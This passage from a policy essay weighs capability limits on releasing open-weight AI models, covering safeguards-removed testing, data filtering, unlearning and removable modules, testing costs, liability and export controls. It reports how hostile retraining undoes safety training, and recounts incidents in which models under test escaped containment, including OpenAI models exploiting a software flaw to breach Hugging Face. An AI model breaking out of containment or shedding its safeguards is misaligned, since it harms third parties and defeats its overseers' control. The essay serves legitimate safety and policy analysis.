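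A laboratory could also reach the same point alone by releasing its model in steps. It could train and publish a weaker version that scores 78, then publish the full model, which scores 83, a month later. Each release would be within the allowance. Officials could forbid this by counting all of a developer's releases in a year together, but they would have more trouble stopping several developers from doing the same thing without coordinating.

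DeepSeek's tiers have a milder form of the problem. Once any developer publishes a very capable model, even if releasing it was a bad decision, every later model that is slightly less capable falls under L1 instead of L2, and DeepSeek can skip the red-line analysis and the committee vote.

What counts as "already available" matters as much as the allowance. If the baseline includes closed models at full strength, an open model that trails them by four to seven months will almost never exceed it. But the public can't use a closed model's full strength without defeating its refusals, filters and monitoring. The fair comparison is with what a misuser could get from the closed service, which is usually less and harder to measure. Leaving closed models out altogether would be too strict when they are easy to jailbreak.

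### Measuring a difference

A relative limit is probably less sensitive to weak testing than a fixed one. Testers who do worse than a real attacker will underestimate C, and under a fixed limit the full error affects the decision. If the same testers use the same methods on the new model and the existing one, they will probably underestimate both, so much of the error cancels when they subtract one score from the other.

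Setting the limit by what is already available works only if testers put equal effort into the new model and the models they compare it with. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but compared it with rival open models it had not fine-tuned, which overstated what gpt-oss added. Tse and colleagues write that most current evaluations still don't measure models systematically against existing baselines. A proper relative test requires removing the safeguards from at least two models and retraining them, which roughly doubles the work.

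Comparing two scores increases the random error. If each score can be off by 4 points either way, and the errors are independent, the difference between them can be off by about √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points. Testers then couldn't tell a 3-point step from no step. In the example, the step at each of the ten releases would look like noise, and the increase would show only when somebody compared the last release with the first.

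Outsiders can check a relative result more easily, though, because anyone can download the strongest open model and the new one and run the same benchmark on both. To check a claim that a model is safely below a red line, they would need to know how the developer connected a benchmark score to a real catastrophe, and DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish that reasoning.

### What a fixed limit gets wrong

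A large defect of the fixed limit is that it can block a model when an equally capable one has already been widely downloaded. Suppose the limit is 94, an open model that scores 97 came out last year, and a new one scores 96. The rule blocks the new model, but a criminal who wants that level of skill can still download the old one. Meanwhile, the public loses whatever else the new model was good at, such as a language the old one handles badly. Critics who call this a ban with no benefit have a good case.

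A new model that scores the same as one already available may still be more dangerous. It might run on a laptop while the old one needs a rack of expensive chips, which would put the same skill within reach of many more people. It might also be a better starting point for further training. A defender of the fixed limit can fairly ask the developer to show that the new model is no cheaper to run, no smaller and no easier to improve before accepting that its release would add no danger.

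Officials could write an exemption into the rule, allowing the release of a model above the limit if an equally dangerous and equally accessible one is already public. But this would partly bring back the moving baseline, because a single release above the limit, whether by a developer who broke the rule or one outside it, would allow every model up to the same level. The exemption wouldn't allow anything stronger, so developers couldn't raise the baseline by following the rule, as they could with an allowance of 5 points each time.

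A fixed limit also needs to be adjustable. The framework from Tse and colleagues treats a threshold as crossed when the combined danger from a model's abilities, its likely users and its setting exceeds what society can absorb. DeepSeek's red-line analysis covers those three factors, according to 观察者网, and the framework adds society's resilience as a fourth. The level of harm stays fixed, but the score that corresponds to it can change. Better screening of DNA orders, for example, could let officials raise the limit on biological skill. A relative limit, by contrast, rises when someone publishes a stronger model, whether or not defenses have improved.

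That difference suggests treating the risk areas separately. In hacking, open models have arguably passed the level at which OpenAI first took precautions, so a fixed limit at that level would mostly stop models no better than those people can already download. A limit above GLM-5.3's level, with an exemption for models that only match what is available, would offer more protection. In biology, nobody has shown publicly that an open model has crossed a comparable line, so a fixed limit could still prevent the first such release. A relative limit handles that first release worst, because the model might be only 3 points better than the one before it.

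## Can a developer make an open model pass without keeping the weights closed?

A fixed limit on biological skill would burden open developers little if they could build strong models that stay under it even after a hostile team has retrained them. The ban argument assumes that they can't. Refusal training doesn't lower C, because testers remove it before measuring. A developer has to weaken the dangerous skill itself, in a way that survives further training.

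### Treating a finished model

A developer can do this most cheaply after the model's main training. Unlearning methods try to make a finished model forget a subject. One of the best, circuit breaking, trains the model so that dangerous topics disrupt its internal processing but other topics don't. Other methods simulate hostile changes during training so that the model learns to withstand them.

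Inventors of such defenses often report that they withstand hostile training on thousands or even tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues write that when other people attack the same defenses, the best ones last only several hundred training steps, each a small update to the weights. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The UK AI Security Institute says attackers can undo current methods in minutes, with dozens of training examples. Part of the problem is that each team picks its own attacks. *TamperBench* (2026), the paper behind the University of Waterloo's testing tool, therefore tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defenses, against the same nine kinds of tampering.

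Even retraining on harmless text can destroy these safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained protected models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, and circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A company could accidentally remove the protection by training such a model on its own documents. O'Brien and colleagues think that safeguards added after training rarely make deep changes to a model's knowledge, so a little more training brings the knowledge back. If testers can retrain a model for a day, such a defense will hardly change its score.

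### Leaving the dangerous material out

Models learn most of what they know in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which they process an enormous body of text. If a developer removes documents on a dangerous subject beforehand, an attacker has no such knowledge to recover and has to teach the model the subject from scratch.

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this on biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text, varying only the data. A simple program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list about biological threats. The strictest filter dropped all the flagged documents, 8.4% of the pretraining text and 9.4% of the text for a shorter final training phase. A milder version used a small AI classifier to check the flagged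 documents in the final phase and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the hardest form of the biology test, in which a model judges each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

The filtered models resisted an attack consisting of 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with defenses added afterwards.

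This is a real improvement, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips and used 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more for very little money. They think the real obstacle is finding good material to train on. The harmless stand-in for dangerous biology text, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make. A set of truly dangerous documents would probably be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much harder.

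Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer from the abstract of a scientific paper, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the documents. This matters for safeguards-removed testing because thorough testers give the model a web browser. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the search engine without the model, so the model adds little. That is probably right for a single fact but less convincing for a long project, where an adviser has to know what to look for. Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether a model that lacks the relevant knowledge but has a search tool does as well on complex tasks as a model that has the knowledge.

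Filtering is also a poor fit for some dangers that companies track. It has worked for broad scientific subjects, but not for behaviors such as producing abusive text or trying to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can learn a behavior from almost anywhere. So filtering could lower a score for biology or chemistry, but it seems much less likely to lower one for manipulation or loss of control. Even in biology, the form of filtering matters. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI found one form ineffective for gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, but this didn't improve on filtering and often made the models better at the test.

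### Putting the dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering removes knowledge that vaccine researchers and security teams need. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to keep that knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can delete. Most of them work at the company AE Studio, and they collaborated with Anthropic. Amodei pointed to this research in his July post for Anthropic.

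Their model has a large shared core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, but the core does so only about half the time. Ordinary text trains the core. A developer who deletes the virology module before publishing the weights removes most of what the model learned from those papers. The modules work in any combination, so one training run yields 16 versions, from one with all four subjects to one with none.

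Roland and colleagues scored each model by how much training a normal model needs to perform as well. A score of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as a normal model did after 60% of its training. If removal were perfect, a model would score 0 on the deleted subjects and at least 1 on everything else. The modular model with 800 million weights matched models trained on filtered data, both on the subjects it kept and on those removed.

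Modules did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. Roland and colleagues labeled only half of the data by subject, which is closer to what a developer sorting billions of web pages would face. The deleted subjects scored 0.85 with filtering, which hardly worked, and 0.60 with modules. Once a module starts to specialize, it seems to absorb similar unlabeled text. But 0.60 is still far from 0, perhaps partly because a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning the language, which the core does anyway.

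Deleting modules also held up against hostile retraining about as well as filtering did, while unlearning mostly failed. But the attack was weak, using about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect a stronger attack to recover part of the skill. They also don't know how well the separation would hold up during the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which every commercial developer does.

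Removable modules mainly help a developer that wants several versions of a model, because filtering the training data would require a separate training run for each. For example, the developer could publish the weights without the dangerous modules and sell vetted customers access to the complete model. A developer that wants only one safe open version gains less, because filtering also takes only one run.

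### Whether protection holds in larger models

The largest model in these two studies had 6.9 billion weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 400 times as many, so it matters a great deal whether the protection grows or shrinks with size.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found mixed results using medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. At 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo filtering as to undo unlearning when the developer had removed individual words and word fragments, but only 1.5 times as many when the developer had removed whole documents. Restoring the filtered knowledge also took less hostile training in larger models, relative to the computing used to train them. Roland and colleagues, who tested models with up to 5 billion weights, instead found that larger filtered models resisted such training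 better.

These findings are compatible, because Roland and colleagues kept the attack the same size while the models grew. Suppose a model with ten times as much pretraining takes three times as many hostile tokens to restore. The attack is then smaller relative to the model's pretraining but three times larger in absolute terms. A safeguards-removed assessment assumes an attacker with a certain budget, so the absolute size matters, and that trend looks favorable so far.

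In the newest work, *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and periodically interrupted pretraining with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. At one billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as many medical tokens to match an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. The trade-off with other knowledge became more favorable as models grew. If attackers are limited by a lack of good training material, a twentyfold increase in the amount they need could matter more than any rise in computing costs.

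Developers of specialized biological models already rely on data filtering in models they release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers have since improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by training it on the missing viral genomes. Virus genomes are in public databases, so an attacker does not face the shortage of material that O'Brien and colleagues hope for.

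### Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has tried filtering on a model of commercial size, though for hacking rather than biology. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Kimi's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as the company scaled up its later training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training text and security tasks among the model's practice exercises. It removed both before publishing the weights and kept the general coding tasks.

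Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. In the test, the model gets the source code of real software with a recently disclosed flaw, such as the Linux kernel, and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the software run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, lists the scores:

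| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only a sixth of its gain over Kimi K3. An attacker could make up much of the difference by trying more often. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would need five attempts to do as well as the uncut model did in three. Real attempts tend to fail in similar ways, so the true number is probably higher, but the extra attempts are unlikely to deter an attacker.

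The comparison also leaves out retraining. The uncut version shows that a model built on Kimi K3's weights, which anyone can download, can reach 90.5%. An attacker with Moonshot's staff and practice exercises could presumably reach that score by retraining the released model. For testers who imitate such an attacker, C is therefore closer to 90 than to 81, whatever the released model scores. Few groups have those resources, and the cut probably makes some difference for a weaker attacker.

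Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that Moonshot aimed to avoid publishing weights that would advance the overall frontier of hacking skill, but did not promise a harmless model. The cut achieved its aim on this test, where the uncut version would have been about 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's open model and the released one is about 5 points behind it. The cut also did little harm to other abilities, since K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

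### Options between open and closed

A developer that can't lower a model's score enough can still change who gets it. The mildest option is a delay, such as GLM-5.3's two-week wait. A delay gives defenders time to patch the flaws the model finds, but it doesn't change the model, so a model that fails will still fail unless officials raise the limit in the meantime.

Giving access only to vetted users is more restrictive. The developer checks who its customers are and hosts the model, so filters and monitoring keep working. The model is in effect closed, so it has to pass only the test for closed models.

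Casper and colleagues also describe technical compromises. In a split deployment, users run part of the model on their own machines and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. The two parts must exchange data constantly to produce each answer, which slows the model, and attackers can often reconstruct the hidden part when it is small. A developer could also restrict a model to approved hardware or publish it encrypted, but the encryption methods can so far handle only models with tens of millions of weights.

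The smallest Llama models knew much less about dangerous biology than the largest, so the simplest compromise, which can often pass, is to publish a small version of a model and sell access to the big one.

Open-source advocates probably wouldn't call most of these arrangements open. The EU's AI Act limits its open-source exemption to models that anyone may use, modify and share, and advocates are at least as strict. When Moonshot published all of Kimi K3's weights under a restrictive license, the newsletter of Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI ran the headline *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The verdicts below are inferred from such standards, since advocates haven't judged each case.

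| Option | What the public can download | Would advocates call it open? |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release that ends in publication | The whole model, later | Yes, once the weights are out |
| Access for vetted users only | Nothing | No |
| Split, hardware-locked or encrypted model | Part of a model, or one that runs only on the developer's terms | No |
| Smaller open version | A complete but weaker model | Yes, for that model only |
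| Version with dangerous subjects left out | A complete model with gaps | Yes, if the license is free enough |

Casper and colleagues agree about the third row: they don't count such releases as open-weight, because users can't run the full model independently.

Filtered and modular models offer the best chance that such a rule wouldn't amount to a ban, because anyone can still download, run and adapt them. But if a vaccine company can teach a filtered model virology for its own work, so can someone who intends harm. If a developer found a way to block all such retraining, the model might pass the strictest test, but advocates of open weights would lose much of what they value in them.

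### How far the score could move

For biology, filtering the training data could plausibly bring a strong model under a limit, depending on the attacker. In an invented example, the limit is 94 and an unfiltered model scores 97 after testers strip its safeguards and retrain it. A filtered version might score 70 for an ordinary user, 76 for a skilled developer with a few hundred documents, 89 for a professional team that spends heavily on training material, and 97 for an actor able to recreate everything the developer left out. It would pass against all but the last. A rule would therefore have to state how much dangerous material testers may collect, as well as how much computing they may use.

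Modules could change the score about as much as filtering does if the results hold at larger sizes, but that is very uncertain. Defenses added after training would barely change it. A developer can change it as much as they like by choosing a smaller model, but would lose everything else the larger model does well.

Filtering is less promising for hacking. The knowledge needed to make a pathogen is specialized, and a filter that dropped about 9% of documents removed most of the knowledge used as a stand-in for it without hurting other abilities. Software flaws are mistakes in ordinary code, and finding them takes the same skills as fixing them: reading unfamiliar code, working out how it handles unexpected input, and testing a guess. After Moonshot removed the security material, its model was still excellent at programming and solved 81% of the exploit tasks.

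Attackers can also fill gaps in a model's hacking training more easily than gaps in its biology training. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit worked, so an attacker can generate exercises and let the model practice, much as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Checking whether a biological procedure works takes a laboratory, materials and weeks. O'Brien and colleagues base much of their hope on the shortage of good training material, which is therefore a weaker obstacle in hacking.

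A model can be good at coding but much weaker at exploits for a while. Kimi K3 rivaled the best American models at front-end coding but fell far behind them in CAISI's exploit tests. Moonshot then trained the model further on a broad range of tasks, and it gained most of the exploit skill even though the company had removed the security material. Roland and colleagues separated cybersecurity into its own module, but they measured how well the model predicted the text of cybersecurity research papers, which is weak evidence of whether it could break into anything.

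Moonshot's cut would have been enough to pass a limit set near the level of DeepSeek's open model. If officials had set the limit at the level of Kimi K3, Moonshot would have had to remove another 48 points, and the model would probably have lost much of the coding skill that people wanted it for.

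## What would the rule cost, and would it work if other countries did not adopt it?

A developer that could get its model under the limit might still not publish it, because the test costs too much or because it fears lawsuits over what other people do with the weights. Lawmakers can reduce both problems, but they have much less control over developers in other countries, who may publish an equally capable model.

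### What a serious test costs

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes three ways of testing for misuse. Automated tests are broad and easy to repeat, but they miss the trial and error of a real attempt. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. In human uplift trials, testers measure how much a model helps people with a task.

OpenAI's gpt-oss test is the best public guide to the price, although OpenAI relied mostly on automated tests. A test of that kind might cost about $1.5 million:

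| Item | Rough cost | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for hostile retraining | $1,000,000 | The smallest budget OpenAI assumed its attacker would have |
| Biology text and test questions | $200,000 | What the harmless stand-in used by O'Brien and colleagues cost |
| Ten specialists for 20 business days | $300,000 | An assumed $30,000 each |

The $1.5 million estimate is crude, because it leaves out hacking exercises and human trials, and careful testers might need less computing than the attacker they imitate. But it gives an idea of who could afford the tests. They would add 0.5% to the costs of a company that spent $300 million training a model, and 50% to those of a startup that spent $3 million adapting someone else's weights.

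A small laboratory may find the tools and experts harder to get than the money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company did the retraining with its "field-leading training stack", the software and methods it uses on its own models. A startup can't buy that stack. It can hire outside biologists and security experts, but few people know enough about weapons to judge a model's answers, and every developer covered by the rule would want them at the same time.

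Testers also have to keep the model contained. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began as an OpenAI hacking test with some safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. OpenAI had cut the models off from the wider internet, but they got online by finding a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the program that supplied them with software packages (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

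Outside testers can make similar mistakes. MacCarthy describes a test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in which the testing company, Irregular, misconfigured the system, and the model reached the internet and altered another company's internal systems. A law requiring dozens of laboratories to run hacking tests on models without safeguards would create more chances for such accidents, so it would also need to set containment standards.

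A government laboratory could take on much of this work. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that CAISI could need as much as $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it, which is less than the cost of training one leading model. The total includes $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards and $13.7 million to monitor AI and run the evaluations. The rest would go to computing, contractors and other staff. If CAISI spent the whole $13.7 million on tests at $1.5 million each, it could run nine.

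Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers already get days with a new model instead of weeks, and that they often share one connection to it with strict limits on use. With open weights, testers can avoid the shared connection and its limits because the developer can give them their own copy. But they still need the computing power to run it, and Axios reports that good security benchmarks are becoming prohibitively expensive to build.

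Officials could limit delays by setting a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release but let developers go ahead if CAISI didn't finish in time. The Institute points out that the strength of such a requirement depends on CAISI's capacity. Developers can't recall open weights, so a late result is of little use. Unless the testers have enough staff to meet it, a short deadline protects developers from delays but leaves the public less protected.

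### Exemptions for smaller developers

Lawmakers have usually exempted small developers, as California's SB 53 does from its heaviest duties. A size threshold is easy to administer and helps most startups and universities, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

An exemption based on capability would match the risk more closely. Under METR's template safety policy, a developer whose models are well behind the leading ones runs low-cost evaluations, and moves to thorough ones when its models catch up. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a cheap way to tell which developers need the thorough evaluations. Testers check whether a new model consistently scores lower on benchmarks, such as those for biology, than a model already judged safe enough to release.

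In an invented example, developers publish 40 notable open models in a year, and only five come near the limit. Fully testing every model, at $1.5 million each, would cost $60 million. Giving every model a $50,000 screening test and fully testing only those five would cost $2 million plus $7.5 million, or $9.5 million, and most developers would pay $50,000.

The screening test would need a generous margin, because further training can make a model much more capable, as it did when Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. Testers would also have to remove a model's refusals before screening it.

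The legal scholar Atkinson (2025) argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that open models should meet the same standards as closed ones, with a narrow safe harbor (protection from liability for those who meet set conditions) for genuine non-commercial research. The safe harbor would protect many university projects. But a criminal can download a university's weights as easily as a company's, so the conditions would have to cover what the model can do as well as why someone made it.

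### Liability for modified copies

Many open developers fear lawsuits more than testing. When SB 1047 reached Governor Newsom's desk, Miller (2024) reported that developers and their backers thought it imposed unreasonable liability on people who weren't seeking a profit and couldn't control what others did with their technology (*Controversial California AI safety bill raises concerns about future of open-source products*). According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the bill treated a fine-tuned copy as a new model only after at least 3 × 10^25 computing operations of further training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the original developer would have stayed responsible for nearly every copy altered this way.

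Lawmakers could instead hold whoever deploys a modified model liable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper critical of restrictions on open weights, lists the EU's 2024 product liability directive as a tool for this. Liability suits a company that sells a modified model to hospitals, because the company has customers, assets and an address, but a court cannot easily reach an anonymous extortion gang or its assets.

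Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, finds a better principle in a dispute over collecting users' ages. California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 required operating system providers to collect a user's age at account setup and pass an age range to apps. That was feasible for Apple or Microsoft, but volunteers maintain many versions of the free operating system Linux, and some of these have no central accounts. After open-source developers complained, legislators revised the law so that it no longer treats someone as an operating system provider if they distribute the system under a license that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado did something similar.

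Slater concludes that obligations should follow what a developer actually knows and controls, and that developers shouldn't have a broad duty to police what happens downstream. He also warns that open-source communities often lack the lawyers and engineers to win such changes. But developers' complaints aren't always sound. In a draft letter about another California law, the AI Transparency Act, the Software Freedom Conservancy, which supports free software, accused AI companies of deliberately misunderstanding open-source licenses to oppose a bill they disliked.

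The California exemption would be a bad template for a rule on dangerous capabilities. An exemption for anyone whose license allows copying and modification would cover the very models that testing without safeguards is meant to assess. The exemption worked for age checks because Apple and Microsoft could still do the checks for most users. If a model with its safeguards removed helps someone make a pathogen, there may be no other company able to step in.

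Under Slater's principle, a duty to test before release is fair because the developer has full control over the weights and can find out what they can do. Open-ended liability for strangers' copies is unfair because the developer has no control over the weights after release. A law could protect a developer from claims over modified copies if its model passed the specified test, but withdraw that protection if the developer had tested dishonestly or carelessly, or hidden a result. The Institute for Security and Technology opposes a blanket safe harbor because liability for severe harms gives a developer's other duties force. A conditional safe harbor would preserve much of that pressure.

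### The Manhattan Institute's trade

The best-known recent "safe harbor" proposal concerns a different kind of liability. The leading laboratories have asked for protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together on security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes granting this protection on the condition that each laboratory publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations.

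Gupta and his colleagues think a main reason developers build on Chinese models is that American releases are too irregular for other companies to plan around. Regular releases would also let hosting companies compete to run American weights cheaply.

The trade partly answers the claim that the rule would be a ban in practice. A test alone only gives developers reasons not to publish, but the trade would give laboratories something valuable in return for publishing. It might also persuade them to spend money on filtering dangerous material out of the open versions, because failing the test would put them behind schedule.

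It doesn't help the developers who complain most, because a startup that already publishes its weights may have little use for an antitrust exemption and would still face the cost of the test and the fear of lawsuits over modified copies. The schedule also doesn't change whether a model passes. If officials fixed the limit at the hacking skill of GPT-5.3-Codex, an open version of that model would fail in 2027 just as on launch day. If they fixed it at the level of Mythos Preview, the open version of GPT-5.3-Codex would probably pass.

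The proposal also depends on the laboratories needing the exemption. An article in Just Security argues that they do, because the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere about security. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. If it is, the government would be giving competitors room to collude in exchange for releases it could have paid for directly.

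Hedlin proposes that the government set performance and safety criteria, promise a sum to any American laboratory whose open-weight model meets them, and pay only on delivery. This would address the cost of testing more directly than an antitrust exemption, because any qualifying laboratory could use the money to recover that cost. Hedlin thinks the government would have to commit tens of billions of dollars.

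### If the weights are available from abroad

Even a cheap and well-designed test might achieve little if only one country required it. As Hedlin notes, most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so an American rule that applied only to American developers would leave the strongest ones online. Another article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China's progress and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

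How much a national rule achieves depends on how far the blocked model is ahead of the best foreign model that anyone can download. Suppose officials block an American model that scores 97 on an index of dangerous capability. If the best downloadable foreign model scores 96, the rule keeps one point of capability from attackers. If it scores 80, the rule keeps back 17 points, at least until foreign developers catch up. If foreign developers keep publishing their models and stay four to seven months behind in hacking, blocking an American laboratory from releasing its very best model would delay attackers' access to that level of hacking ability by about half a year.

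MacCarthy argues that a ban would be worthwhile even if criminals still downloaded the weights. People mostly get models from platforms like Hugging Face, or run them on computers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the law can regulate all of these companies. Under a ban, a failed model would circulate only illegally, and ordinary companies wouldn't use it. He compares this with gun laws, which he thinks have greatly improved public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

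His reply is strongest for very large models. Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight. Running a model that size well takes a rack of expensive chips, which most people would have to rent from a cloud company, and that company can refuse to host the model. Hosting companies have no such control over a model that runs on a laptop once someone has downloaded it.

The gun comparison also fits some harms better than others. If a ban cuts the number of people using a model stripped of its safeguards for fraud by 90%, it prevents most of the harm. But a single competent group might be enough to cause a pandemic, and it could get a copy through file sharing or run the model on its own machines abroad. MacCarthy accepts that facilities and customers outside American jurisdiction are the real gap.

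### The limits of export controls

The US government can't close that gap by putting export controls on weights. Khawam (2026) argues in Lawfare's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Tech Policy Press notes that export licensing rules for AI models have so far not covered open-weight models, because nobody can contain their spread after publication. According to an article in Just Security, requiring developers to check who is downloading would end open access and do little about misuse inside the United States.

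Closed models are much easier to control than open ones, but restricting foreign access to them still proved clumsy. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Khawam writes that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. About 100 cybersecurity leaders protested that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 around the same time and cited the order as evidence that American models were unreliable, and its share price rose by a third.

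Chips are easier to control than weights because they are physical goods that few companies can make. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule may slow the training of the next Kimi or GLM models, but it doesn't affect weights already online, and it restricts safe and dangerous models alike.

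### The case for agreement with China

MacCarthy proposes that the United States and China cooperate on three shared dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control of AI. The two governments already work together against child pornography networks and online scam centers. He argues that making access to the American market depend on a safety test would give China a reason to take part and American negotiators something to offer.

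China could hardly object in principle, because it already requires foreign and domestic developers to get its internet regulator's approval before offering a model to the Chinese public, according to the Just Security article on regulating Chinese models. The regulator screens for political content, not weapons risks. The article suggests that a neutral international agency might eventually run the safety tests, so that countries would not have to trust each other's laboratories.

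Hedlin thinks the United States would bargain better if it had strong open models of its own, because both sides would then be giving something up. If China alone had models capable enough to fall under the agreement, the American proposal would look like an attempt to cripple a competitor. He also wants the US to share methods for making open models safer, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

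China has commercial reasons to resist such a rule. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes China's strategy as giving the weights away and selling the products around them. In July 2026 Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). But the draft controls it published in October exempt technology already made public through open-source releases (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*).

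Chinese companies have nonetheless taken some steps on their own. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, DeepSeek wrote a release condition (though its policy soon disappeared from its website), and Moonshot cut security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro. In one respect, an agreement would be easier to monitor than many arms treaties, because open-weight releases are public. Testers in any country could download a model and check the developer's results. The weights could not be recalled by then, so the agreement would have to be enforced by threatening the developer's next model or its access to foreign markets.

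### What defenders lose when a release is blocked

The breach of Hugging Face is the best evidence that open weights help defenders. OpenAI's models attacked the company from 9 to 13 July 2026. They got in through a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers run their code, then stole credentials and spread to other systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attackers left a log of more than 17,000 events.

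Hugging Face wanted AI to help read the log, which meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. The safety systems of the hosted models it tried first, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, couldn't tell a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials went to another company's servers.

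A strict rule might have taken that option away. GLM-5.2 was borderline under a limit on hacking ability set at the level of GPT-5.3-Codex, so officials could have blocked it a month before the attack. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have passed and might have worked in its place, but nobody has tested this. GLM-5.2 would have passed easily if the limit had been set at the level of Mythos Preview.

The incident is weaker evidence against the rule than it first appears. Reading a log requires much less skill than breaking into a network, so defenders may not need the newest open model. The provider of a closed model could also approve security teams in advance so that the model doesn't refuse their requests. Anthropic does this for selected organizations through Project Glasswing, its program for using its hacking models to find and fix flaws. But the victim's data would still leave its own machines,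 and a company attacked at the weekend can't wait for approval. Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model ready to run before an incident, and says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes the most credible uses of open weights for security teams, for now, as narrow jobs such as sorting reports, drafting patches and examining private code that a company can't send to an outside service. Users still pay for computing and engineers, and a cheap model that reports many false flaws can cost more overall, since somebody has to check each one. If older open models can do most of this work, blocking the most dangerous new one would hurt defenders less than the phrase "taking the best tools away" suggests.

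Attackers can use an open model as a tool, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they can also study it to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which is harder to do through a monitored service.

### Why biology may be different

In hacking, attackers and defenders both look for flaws in software. A defender who finds one can send everyone a fix within days, though hospitals and small firms are often slow to install it. Amodei worries in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that biology favors the attacker.

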